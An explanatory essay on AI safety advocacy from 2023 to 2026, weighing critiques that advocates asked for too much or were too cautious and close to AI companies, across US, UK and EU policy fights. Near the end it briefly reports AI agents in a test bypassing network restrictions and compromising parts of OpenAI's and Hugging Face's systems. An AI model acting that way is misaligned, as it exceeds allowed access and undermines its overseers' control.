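# Strategic errors and overreach by AI safety advocates, 2023–2025

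## The advocates, their proposals and the retreat from 2023 to 2025

AI safety advocates are the people and groups who press for policy against catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems that escape human control. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, governments took up their concerns with surprising speed. Britain called a summit, the US president signed an executive order, and the European Union agreed on rules for the largest models. By the middle of 2025, most of the same governments were talking about growth, adoption and the race with China. Analysts have since written a number of post-mortems, and they disagree about what the advocates did wrong. Some think the advocates demanded too much, others that they demanded too little and trusted the AI companies, and still others that they lost to forces no campaign could have beaten.

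### Who the advocates were

People write of "the movement" as if it had a headquarters. It never did, and its best-known groups wanted quite different things.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the most visible of them in early 2023. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded it in 2014, and its *About us* page lists a staff of twenty-odd, mostly in policy, outreach and grantmaking. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, took a different approach with a one-sentence statement. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and proposed no policy, which is presumably why the heads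 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied in Washington. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described the mission as convincing Congress directly to pass strong AI safety legislation. CAIP drafted a model bill under which developers would need a licence and independent auditors would evaluate their systems. By 2025 CAIP was close to shutting down because the usual donors would not fund it.

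PauseAI held public protests instead. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in Utrecht in May 2023 to seek a temporary, worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems, under an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Stop AI, which activists in Oakland formed in 2024, wants an outright ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

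The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, founded in 2000, is much older than any of these. For most of its history it worked on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change, because its staff had come to doubt that anyone would solve alignment in time. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states that the aim is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI hoped the shutdown would last "a very long time", whereas FLI had asked for six months.

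Much of the money came from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, funded many groups, but not all of them depended on it. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry records $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy to FLI, which is little compared with FLI's endowment of roughly $666 million in 2021. CAIP, by contrast, could not survive without the usual donors.

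AI ethics researchers and campaigners are a separate group, although outsiders often confuse them with AI safety advocates. They are concerned mainly with present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and concentrated corporate power. Some regard talk of human extinction as a distraction from these harms.

### The terms of the argument

Nearly all the proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Legislators who want to regulate only these models need a way to identify them, ideally before release. The usual proxy is the amount of arithmetic used in training. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and a compute threshold is the number of FLOPs above which a legal duty applies. The EU's law uses 10²⁵, or ten trillion trillion. The proxy is crude because better methods get more capability out of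 the same arithmetic, but a company can estimate its compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model for dangers.

The rules that apply above the threshold vary widely. A duty to report test results to the government is fairly light, while licensing is a heavy requirement because the developer needs a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model. Licensing is also hard to reconcile with open-weight models (often loosely called open source), whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because no regulator can recall the parameters once they are released. EU law calls a model usable for many tasks a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, and it imposes extra duties for GPAI models with "systemic risk".

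Opponents of licensing often allege regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape rules for their own benefit. Pre-emption means that federal law overrides US state laws. Arguments about whether current models are dangerous tend to depend on uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task beyond what they could manage with web search or other existing tools.

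### From ChatGPT to the midterms of 2026

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) shows the retreat by comparing successive G7 documents. In 2023 the G7 governments produced a code of conduct for AI developers, with advice on testing for biological threats and even for "self-replicating" models. The G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 does not contain the word "safety".

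- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within four months 58% of American adults had heard of it.
- March 2023: FLI published its letter calling for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people signed.
- May 2023: CAIS published its statement on extinction, and OpenAI's chief executive testified before Congress.
- October 2023: President Biden signed an executive order that obliged developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government.
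- November 2023: Britain held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test models.
- December 2023: EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, with duties for GPAI models. It entered into force in August 2024.
- May 2024: A bipartisan group of four senators under Chuck Schumer published a policy roadmap after nine "Insight Forums". As Center Forward (2026) describes it, the roadmap gave Senate committees topics to consider.
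- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive models.
- January 2025: Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the Biden order.
- February 2025: The summit series reached Paris as the "AI Action Summit", where Vice President JD Vance declared that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain soon renamed its body the AI Security Institute.
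- June 2025: The US government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress was meanwhile considering a moratorium on state AI laws, the dispute behind Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate struck the moratorium out in July.
- August and September 2025: The EU's duties for GPAI models began to apply. Investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund for candidates friendly to the AI industry. Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law than the one he had vetoed.
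- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.
- November 2026: Democrats won both houses of Congress in midterm elections in which AI was an issue.

Governments retreated from AI safety more in what they said than in their laws. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone calls the change from a "Safety" summit to an "Action" summit perhaps the best illustration of how political interest waxes and wanes, but renaming a summit commits governments to little. Kraus concedes that the British institute's new name could be called a surface-level makeover, though the institute also dropped its earlier promise to study bias. Some changes went further. The European Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability, and the American institute took on the task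 of protecting US companies from burdensome foreign regulation. Yet the AI Act stayed in force, and US states kept passing AI laws, including eighteen in California alone by Kraus's count. He attributes the shift mainly to the Trump administration, rivalry between countries, industry pressure and AI's commercial success.

Alarm about AI then returned, but it did not produce a law. In mid-September 2026, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance of Congress acting before the midterms was essentially gone. The Sanders and Casar bills followed a week later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Casar's version would forbid anyone to train or modify systems above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. Reckless breaches of some provisions could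 bring up to 20 years in prison. This is much harsher than anything in FLI's 2023 letter, so it is difficult to argue that the letter permanently put a pause beyond discussion, though it may still have done harm in the meantime.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But that answer combines AI with data centers, which people resent for their use of power and water, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures against them. The 56% therefore doesn't measure concern about catastrophe. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin ranks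 AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash, though his organisation has EA roots and every reason to welcome the result. He does report that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

Trump can still veto legislation. Overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. By the end of November, the new demand had led mostly to preparation. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, Lau and colleagues note, and Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill on frontier models so that it would pre-empt only weaker state laws.

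### What insiders called mistakes before the defeats

Complaints about the advocates began well before SB 1047 failed or Trump won. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. His last question was whether the AI safety community had made or was making any big mistakes.

| Complaint | How many of the 17 raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract theoretical argument | 9 |
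| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor messaging | 6 (4 of them thought some voices too extreme or weird) |
| Concern about safety helped to create OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, probably for the worse | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Too close to the leading companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause is bad | 3 (one interviewee favoured a pause) |
| Slow to see what public opinion and policy could do | 3 |

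People grouped under the same heading disagreed a fair amount. Of the eight who complained of insularity, two meant that their colleagues had dismissed AI ethics researchers, and two others meant jargon. On messaging, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic faulted Conjecture, a London AI company alarmed about AI's risks, for attacking responsible scaling policies as too weak. These policies are companies' voluntary promises to add safeguards as their models grow more capable. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, thought advocates were too timid and should say plainly that AI might take over.

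These counts are minimums, because McLean did not put every theme to every interviewee. Three people called pause advocacy bad, but that does not mean the other 14 approved of it. He also warns in the introduction to *Big Picture AI Safety* that the sample may not represent the field. He chose people partly for their seniority and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many of his interviewees criticised MIRI. Five of the 17 worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, and only one, Holly Elmore of PauseAI, was running a protest campaign. One reader objected that the list leaned towards Open Philanthropy, the companies and their friends, and underrepresented people who think like MIRI, Conjecture, CAIS or FLI. If so, the count of three who found the community too close to the companies is probably too low.

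Another reader noticed that the complaints fall into two groups, each apparently aimed at the people making the other. Some critics want the community to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme, and to drop the call for a pause. Others want it to be more independent, more distant from the companies and more interested in policy. The reader allows that these views are not strictly opposed, since a person could think pauses overrated and policy underrated. In practice, the two sets of demands conflict. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, the post in which McLean set out these answers, says that some groups are afraid of sounding extreme, and that others fear colleagues anxious to sound normal will talk up AI-made bioweapons while privately worrying more about something else.

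The interviews have faults, but unlike later post-mortems, they took place before the events, so nobody can dismiss their warnings as hindsight. The interviews do not show that the people who gave the warnings were right.

### When a failure counts as an error

A strategic error is a choice that set back the advocates' own aims compared with a realistic alternative, and that they could have recognised as worse at the time. Most published complaints fall well short of this standard.

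A criticism of the advocates has to be accurate about what a group said or did, and not confuse it with another group or rely on an opponent's caricature. It also has to show that the group did harm compared with a specific alternative. A critic who says "they should have asked for less" needs to say which bill they should have supported and who would have voted for it. Harm also depends on what each group wanted. A letter that embarrassed a lobbyist working for a modest reporting rule may have served PauseAI well. Finally, the criticism has to consider what people could have known at the time from polls, precedents and colleagues' warnings. If it depends on facts nobody could reasonably have known, it relies on hindsight.

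An invented case shows why the last test matters. A charity wants a state law on chemical leaks. It can back a strict bill that would prevent 100 leaks a year or a mild one that would prevent 40. The mild bill has a 90% chance of passing. The strict bill will pass if the governor wins re-election and fail if she loses, and in spring her chance of winning is 70% in every poll. On average, the strict bill would prevent 0.7 × 100 = 70 leaks a year and the mild one 0.9 × 40 = 36, so the charity backs the strict bill. In October a scandal breaks, the governor loses, and the state gets no law.

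That is a worse result than the mild bill would probably have brought, but the charity still chose well. If the spring polls had given the governor a 30% chance, the strict bill would have been worth 30, less than the mild bill's 36, and the same choice followed by the same defeat would have been an error. If no legislator had been willing to sponsor the mild bill, the charity would have given up nothing by backing the strict one, whatever the polls showed. Nobody can give such odds for a Senate vote in 2023, so many of the disputes depend on how likely the milder alternative was to pass.

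## The view that advocates asked for too much too early

Some critics think the advocates were right about the danger but asked for too much too early. When ChatGPT made politicians curious about AI, the advocates asked them for binding rules on systems that nobody had yet built. According to these critics, the advocates won few lasting laws and made many enemies. Anton Leicht (2024) made this case most fully in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, a month after Trump's election. Leicht, then a doctoral researcher who also worked on policy at the think tank KIRA, accepts that the risks are real but criticizes the advocates' tactics.

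### Leicht's case against early rules

The models of 2023 could not yet do most of what advocates feared, so persuading legislators to restrict them took vivid stories about future models that could. Leicht writes that policy groups usually hedged these stories carefully, but that the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage while people remembered the frightening scenarios. When a scenario doesn't happen by the time listeners remember being told it would, they discount the next warning, even if it is better founded. He thinks this happened with AI-assisted bioweapons after evidence suggested that the current danger was limited.

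Such rules also create immediate, visible work for developers, who have to file reports and handle other new paperwork. The benefit is preventing a disaster years later, and voters notice no improvement in their lives in the meantime. Politicians therefore find it hard to win support for the rules, particularly where people already complain of too much bureaucracy.

A rule with real penalties also gives its opponents a reason to join forces. Leicht expected the coalition against SB 1047 to be faster and more effective the next time, because its members now knew one another and knew which attacks worked. Most of them had kept opposing the bill even after its sponsors made concessions. The advocates' allies could also hurt their cause. In Europe, advocates wanted rules for general-purpose models but ended up defending the whole AI Act alongside groups whose other demands industry and the right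 disliked. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier to portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI down to protect jobs.

Leicht doubts that this effort made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. It drew attention to the issue, but he expects smaller AI accidents would have done so in time. He thinks advocates should have put their effort into government institutes that study and test AI, and left binding rules for a later opportunity.

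Leicht attaches two conditions to his charge that advocates moved too early. First, it applies only to those who wanted a strong position for later fights. Advocates who believed that 2023 was their only chance had no reason to hold back, and he says they should arguably have pushed harder. The charge therefore hardly applies to MIRI, which doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time.

The second condition is that AI's dangers grow fairly smoothly. Leicht grants that his case weakens if they arrive in a jump, with no smaller accidents to alarm people beforehand. Within three months he was taking that possibility more seriously, warning in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025) that AI could go well right up until it goes very badly, and that waiting for a wake-up call was not a compelling strategy. That warning is hard to reconcile with his case for waiting. If moderate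 harms will reliably alarm the public, the advocates could have waited, but if they won't, 2023 may have been as good a moment as any.

The events of 2026 give each of these ideas some support. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack. Trump officials who had spent months dismissing the risks began to discuss a licensing regime like the one for new drugs. The administration responded to a demonstrated capability after ignoring warnings, much as Leicht would predict.

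But the government then had to improvise. On 12 June it used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that those powers were not designed for AI and that the company got no due process. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A law passed in calmer times might have prevented this, a drawback of waiting that Leicht's 2024 essay leaves out.

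### A method that worked once

Leicht's February 2025 post is less about what advocates asked for than about how they pursued it. In 2023, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Advocates could bring them respected scientists, who explained the technology and warned of its risks. Leicht credits this method with the advocates' successes in Britain, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, repeatedly met prominent advocates, and the safety institute and the Bletchley summit followed.

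Advocates had only one chance to make a first impression on politicians. By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, often wrongly, and Leicht remarks that people who mistakenly think they are experts are more frustrating to brief. The scientists had also lost their neutrality, and an aide could find out with one search which side an adviser had taken on SB 1047.

Without that easy access, the advocates needed ordinary political strength, and Leicht found they had little of it anywhere. Voters approved of safety rules when pollsters asked, but put other issues first. Neither party had adopted the cause. He wrote that the cause was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not enough for a Democratic victory to make it law. Congress quietly passes some bipartisan bills, but only when they cost little, and the advocates' proposals looked expensive. He also warned the advocates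 against simply renaming safety "security", since officials would notice the same people asking for the same things.

This is hard to fault as a description of early 2025, but it works less well as a forecast. Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028. Bullock reports that by the summer of 2026 the House Democrats' AI commission was complaining that the most ambitious federal safety draft so far "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Republicans also remained open to regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from earlier that year in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The question covered every sort of AI regulation, so the answers don't prove demand for rules on catastrophe, but they do suggest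 that the backlash of 2025 was shallower than it looked.

It's also unclear what the advocates should have done differently in 2023. Expert briefings led to Britain's institute, and Leicht names no other method that would have worked. One obvious alternative was to build a popular base. Leicht lists the lack of one among the movement's weaknesses, but his *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argues against trying to create one.

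### Ngo on power and the resistance to it

Richard Ngo, who was working at OpenAI when he made his argument, has a more general explanation of why AI safety advocates made enemies. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members want the power for. Its members raise large sums and seek influence in governments and companies. They also prefer to hire and fund people who share their concern, recruit students, and argue against publishing some research and model weights. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thinks the safety community does more than most because it judges actions by their results, feels that time is short and concentrates on elites.

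Outsiders can't inspect motives, and a sincere group will often take the same steps as a selfish one, so people who fear a concentration of power resist both. Ngo's examples of this resistance include criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and the movement for open-source AI and faster development. He expects the power struggles to get harder because, as AI matters more, it will attract people who are extremely good at winning them. He advises informing the public, supporting checks on concentrated power, and caring more about whether officials are competent than whether they are already worried about AI.

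A story Politico published in October 2023 fits this account closely. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune column about Politico's findings, reports that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation, Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing for AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics saw a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would direct Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies now.

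The arrangement was legal, because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such fellows, and it was small compared with the industry's own efforts. Lazzaro notes that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places such fellows, also has a respectable purpose. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes it as providing people with technical knowledge to a government short of it. Coverage continued nonetheless, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later called Horizon's fellows "a small army".

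The episode is good evidence that the resistance Ngo describes exists. It is weaker evidence of a strategic error, since Lazzaro's account mentions no bill that the advocates lost over the fellowships. The fellowships don't seem to have brought enormous influence either. Three of the four senators in Schumer's group had a fellow, and the group still produced nothing stronger than its roadmap. Ngo also cautions that people easily overrate bad publicity and that avoiding it is often worse than enduring it. The change most likely to have helped was finding several unconnected funders, which would have kept the expertise and made the fellowships look less like a network.

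In *The Flood*, an essay from July 2026, Leicht reaches a similar conclusion about campaign money. He describes a Democratic primary in New York in which Public First, a pro-safety political fund, backed Alex Bores, while the industry's fund, Leading the Future, spent heavily to stop him. Bores became better known but lost to the man who had been the favourite from the start. Leicht thinks that money from a small, recognisable cluster of groups is easy to counter, because opponents need only point out its source. He wants new donors to spread their money among organisations that don't agree with one another.

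Ngo's argument also poses a problem for Leicht's own alternative. Somebody has to persuade ministers to create a government institute and then fill it with experts, and Politico's critics had objected to placing like-minded experts in government.

### Whether institutes were the better investment

Leicht named a milder alternative. He argued that by late 2024 the British and American safety institutes had built expertise that people on many sides respected, and had met little organised opposition because a new institute imposes nothing on anyone. In his view, advocates should have used the political opening of 2023 to get these institutes funded and written into law. Recommendations from an established government institute would then have been taken seriously when the dangers became more concrete.

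Britain has come close to testing this idea. It founded an institute and passed no frontier AI law that could have provoked a backlash. The institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, though its remit narrowed to centre on security when it was renamed in 2025. But three years after Bletchley, Britain still has no frontier AI law, and the institute's reputation has not so far led to legal duties for developers. This is at best half of what Leicht promised, though one country can't settle the matter, particularly one where few of the leading companies are based.

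The American institute fared worse. It survived the end of Biden's executive order, so Leicht was right that an institution can outlast a presidential order. But it had no statute, so the Commerce Department could turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and tell it to defend American companies against foreign rules. Leicht had wanted a strong institute for occasions like the one in 2026, when Mythos made the danger concrete. But the White House put the National Security Agency in charge of a voluntary programme to test models for offensive cyber capabilities, as Bullock recounts.

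Leicht could fairly reply that nobody had followed his advice to codify the institute, but there may never have been an opportunity to do so. A statute needed Congress, and Schumer's group never produced a bill. Leicht also concedes that the American institute suffered from its association with more contentious policy, since the Biden administration created it during the push he regrets. The AI Act and California's SB 53 kept their duties on developers through the same political changes that altered the institutes' work. On this evidence, binding law held up rather better than institutions that ministers could redirect. Advocates could reasonably have spent more effort on a statute for the institute, but it's much less clear that they had to give up regulation to do it.

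### The advice to stay out of the states

In February 2025 Leicht warned advocates against "poisoned wins", by which he meant broad state AI bills and another fight like the one over SB 1047 in California. He argued that opponents would blame the safety movement whenever such a law caused trouble for a start-up, and that the reward wasn't worth the blame. He thought a Texas law was very unlikely to have much effect on how the most powerful AI turned out.

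The advocates kept working in the states. California passed SB 53, and New York and Illinois also passed frontier safety laws. These laws are modest, and Bullock describes some of their weaknesses. California cannot make developers put anything substantial in their published safety frameworks, so Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a bare, general one. In Illinois, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the companies the least trouble.

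Yet the state laws influenced federal legislation. Parts of the 2026 federal draft copy SB 53 almost word for word, according to Bullock, and Leicht describes the draft as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws. The state laws also gave advocates something to trade. By October 2025 Leicht was urging them to strike a bargain with the "tech right", the Silicon Valley figures allied with Trump, in which the industry would get federal pre-emption and the advocates would get federal safety rules. The industry would have had far less reason to make that bargain if the states had passed no significant laws. His advice against state fights therefore looks mistaken, at least for narrow laws like these, though this conclusion may not apply to the sweeping state bills that worried him most.

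### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a proposal for something like that bargain, called the Great American AI Act. They released it as a discussion draft to gather comments before formally introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two Republicans and two Democrats joined them.

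The bill's safety provisions were substantial. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to audits by independent organisations that CAISI licensed. Violations could cost $1 million each, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), but up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press. CAISI would finally be established in statute, with $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. In return, for three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

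Prominent safety groups rejected the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, complains that the campaign ignored the safety provisions and linked pre-emption to murders and school shootings.

Leicht sees two calculations behind the rejection. The groups expected public concern and new state laws to keep improving the terms on offer. They had also joined a broad alliance against the 2025 moratorium, and its child-safety groups, trade unions and populists would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier models. Leicht does not call either choice unreasonable, but he worries about the lesson other politicians will draw. A member of Congress who cares about safety but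 disagrees with the alliance on an issue such as copyright may conclude that proposing any new idea will draw a hostile advertisement.

The groups' own reasons have more to do with the draft's text. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that it turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling" (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). He argued that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states made a similar objection in a letter (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*).

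Much depends on the word "development". Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) argues that companies do their real safety work during training, so they could challenge almost any rule about an AI system's behaviour as a rule about its development. Bullock finds legal support for this fear in a Supreme Court decision that struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule on children's chatbots might be preempted if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock is sure that parts of existing Texas, California and Colorado law would be preempted. He is more troubled by the loss of laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the models will be more dangerous.

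Bullock's judgement carries some weight because he admires the rest of the draft. He calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone has introduced, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He believes most of the safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if the clause clearly replaced state frontier laws with federal ones and affected nothing else. He also criticises people who reject the whole approach out of hand, because without a law the executive will keep improvising.

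It is hard to show that the rejection did much damage. Leicht admits that the bill was probably never going to pass, so the only harm left to consider is that the rejection discouraged other politicians. Trahan's reworked version, which would spare the stronger state laws, shows that the terms had improved within six months, as the groups had bet they would. In June the groups couldn't have known the midterm results, but the Annenberg survey already gave them grounds to expect a friendlier Congress. Leicht himself had criticised the advocates in 2024 for failing to wait until conditions favoured them.

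The bet may still fail, since no federal law has passed and the industry may not accept audits next time. The groups could also have opposed the clause without rejecting the rest of the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI came close to this when he told the Washington Examiner that he favoured the independent audits and appreciated the attempt at a bipartisan bill, but wanted the states to keep the lead.

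## The view that advocates were too cautious and too close to the companies

Other critics blame the same defeats on too much caution. They say the advocates asked for modest rules, relied on friends inside the AI companies, made little effort to mobilize the public, and lost anyway. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, is the bluntest of these critics, and some effective altruists moved towards her position after SB 1047 failed in California.

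### What moderation bought

Advocates who rejected a pause often argued that nobody would pass one and that asking for it would alienate people who might support something smaller. SB 1047 was a smaller measure that applied only to very large or costly models and mostly required developers to take reasonable care, be open about their safety plans, undergo yearly audits and protect whistleblowers. Leading AI companies fought it anyway, and Newsom vetoed it. The critics conclude that advocates gain nothing by proposing a mild bill, because opponents treat it much as they would treat a harsh one. They also argue that mild proposals make it harder to rally the public, since a demand to stop is easier to understand and march for than third-party audits.

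These critics would rather campaign until politicians seriously consider a pause, even if the eventual law is weaker. They can also point out that the insiders' victories were easy to reverse. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, credits insiders with Biden's executive order and some of the AI Act's testing and transparency duties. By then Trump had revoked the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act.

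But a moderate proposal can be more likely to pass than a pause even if both meet the same hostility. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws, while no legislature has passed a pause. So moderation did achieve something, once advocates became more moderate still. A supporter of a pause can fairly answer that these laws passed because they require so little of the companies. The dispute then depends on how much a published safety framework is worth.

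### Friends in the companies

Elmore's other complaint is about loyalty. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a June 2026 podcast, she told Liron Shapira that people with equity in those companies partly hope the companies win, and that this influences many people at the core of the safety community. She called Joe Carlsmith, who had recently joined Anthropic, a sellout. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said. She thinks safety staff at the companies want to reach an age of superhuman AI without an accident, whereas she wants elected governments to decide whether to enter that age at all. She compares AI development to a speeding train without brakes, and distrusts anyone who is reluctant to stop it first and discuss the destination later.

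Equity is a real conflict of interest, but an outsider can't infer from it what its owner believes. People can also have honest reasons for supporting a company. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people worried about AI, defends Anthropic as the most safety-conscious developer and the likely source of much future alignment research. Such support may still be unwise. Daniel Filan, one of the researchers McLean interviewed, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong.

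### Whether the warnings speeded up AI

Filan's comparison points to a more serious charge, that the people who warned about AI helped bring it about. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) made an early version of this charge, and Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) made the fullest one. The charge usually merges three claims: that advocates helped found the leading laboratories, that their warnings advertised AI to investors, and that they are pushing governments into an arms race.

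The evidence for this view is strongest on the founding of the laboratories. The investor Peter Thiel, a donor to MIRI under its earlier name, met DeepMind's founder at a MIRI event and became DeepMind's first investor. Jaan Tallinn of FLI also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at an FLI conference months before they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and received a board seat. Dario and Daniela Amodei then left OpenAI to start Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment, and soon took $500 million from FTX, EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried's company. Landau-Taylor adds that EA leaders invited these laboratories to recruit at their conferences from 2015 to 2022.

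He also says that people could have foreseen the danger. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the rationalist community, including the head of MIRI, whether their warnings might inspire others to build the technology. Both already knew the argument and thought it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risk. This is one man's recollection, but five of McLean's 17 experts also counted the founding of the laboratories among the community's mistakes.

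It's much harder to say how far AI would have advanced without them. Google had strong AI researchers outside DeepMind, and in 2017 some of them published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Nearly all of these events also took place before 2023, and the people responsible were mostly donors and company founders. Landau-Taylor includes PauseAI in the coalition he blames, but it was not founded until May 2023.

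The claim that warnings about AI served as advertising comes mainly from Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea that language models are close to AGI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), he wrote that people who predicted imminent AGI had given the AI companies "essentially free publicity". He argued that their predictions made the companies rich and convinced the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. But he names no investor who acted because of a warning, and ChatGPT, which anyone could try for free, was surely a better advertisement than a letter about extinction. He does name one official, defense secretary Pete Hegseth, and attributes his aggression in a dispute with Anthropic "perhaps in part" to the hype.

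Marcus also assumes that the talk of imminent AGI was hype. In support he reprinted his list of weaknesses from the summer of 2025, when he found it hard to name any domain in which language models truly acted without human intervention. Much of that list is now out of date, and examples of autonomous action are no longer hard to find. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tasks can measure. In July, AI agents in an internal test bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face, as Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand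 pause on advanced AI* reports.

Marcus may still be right about AGI itself. The forecasts he mocked predicted it within two or three years of mid-2025, and that time isn't up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reported that AI agents had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Still, rapid progress makes it harder to accuse the advocates of overselling. It doesn't refute the claim that they attracted money to AI, since an accurate warning about a powerful technology could attract investors at least as well as a false one.

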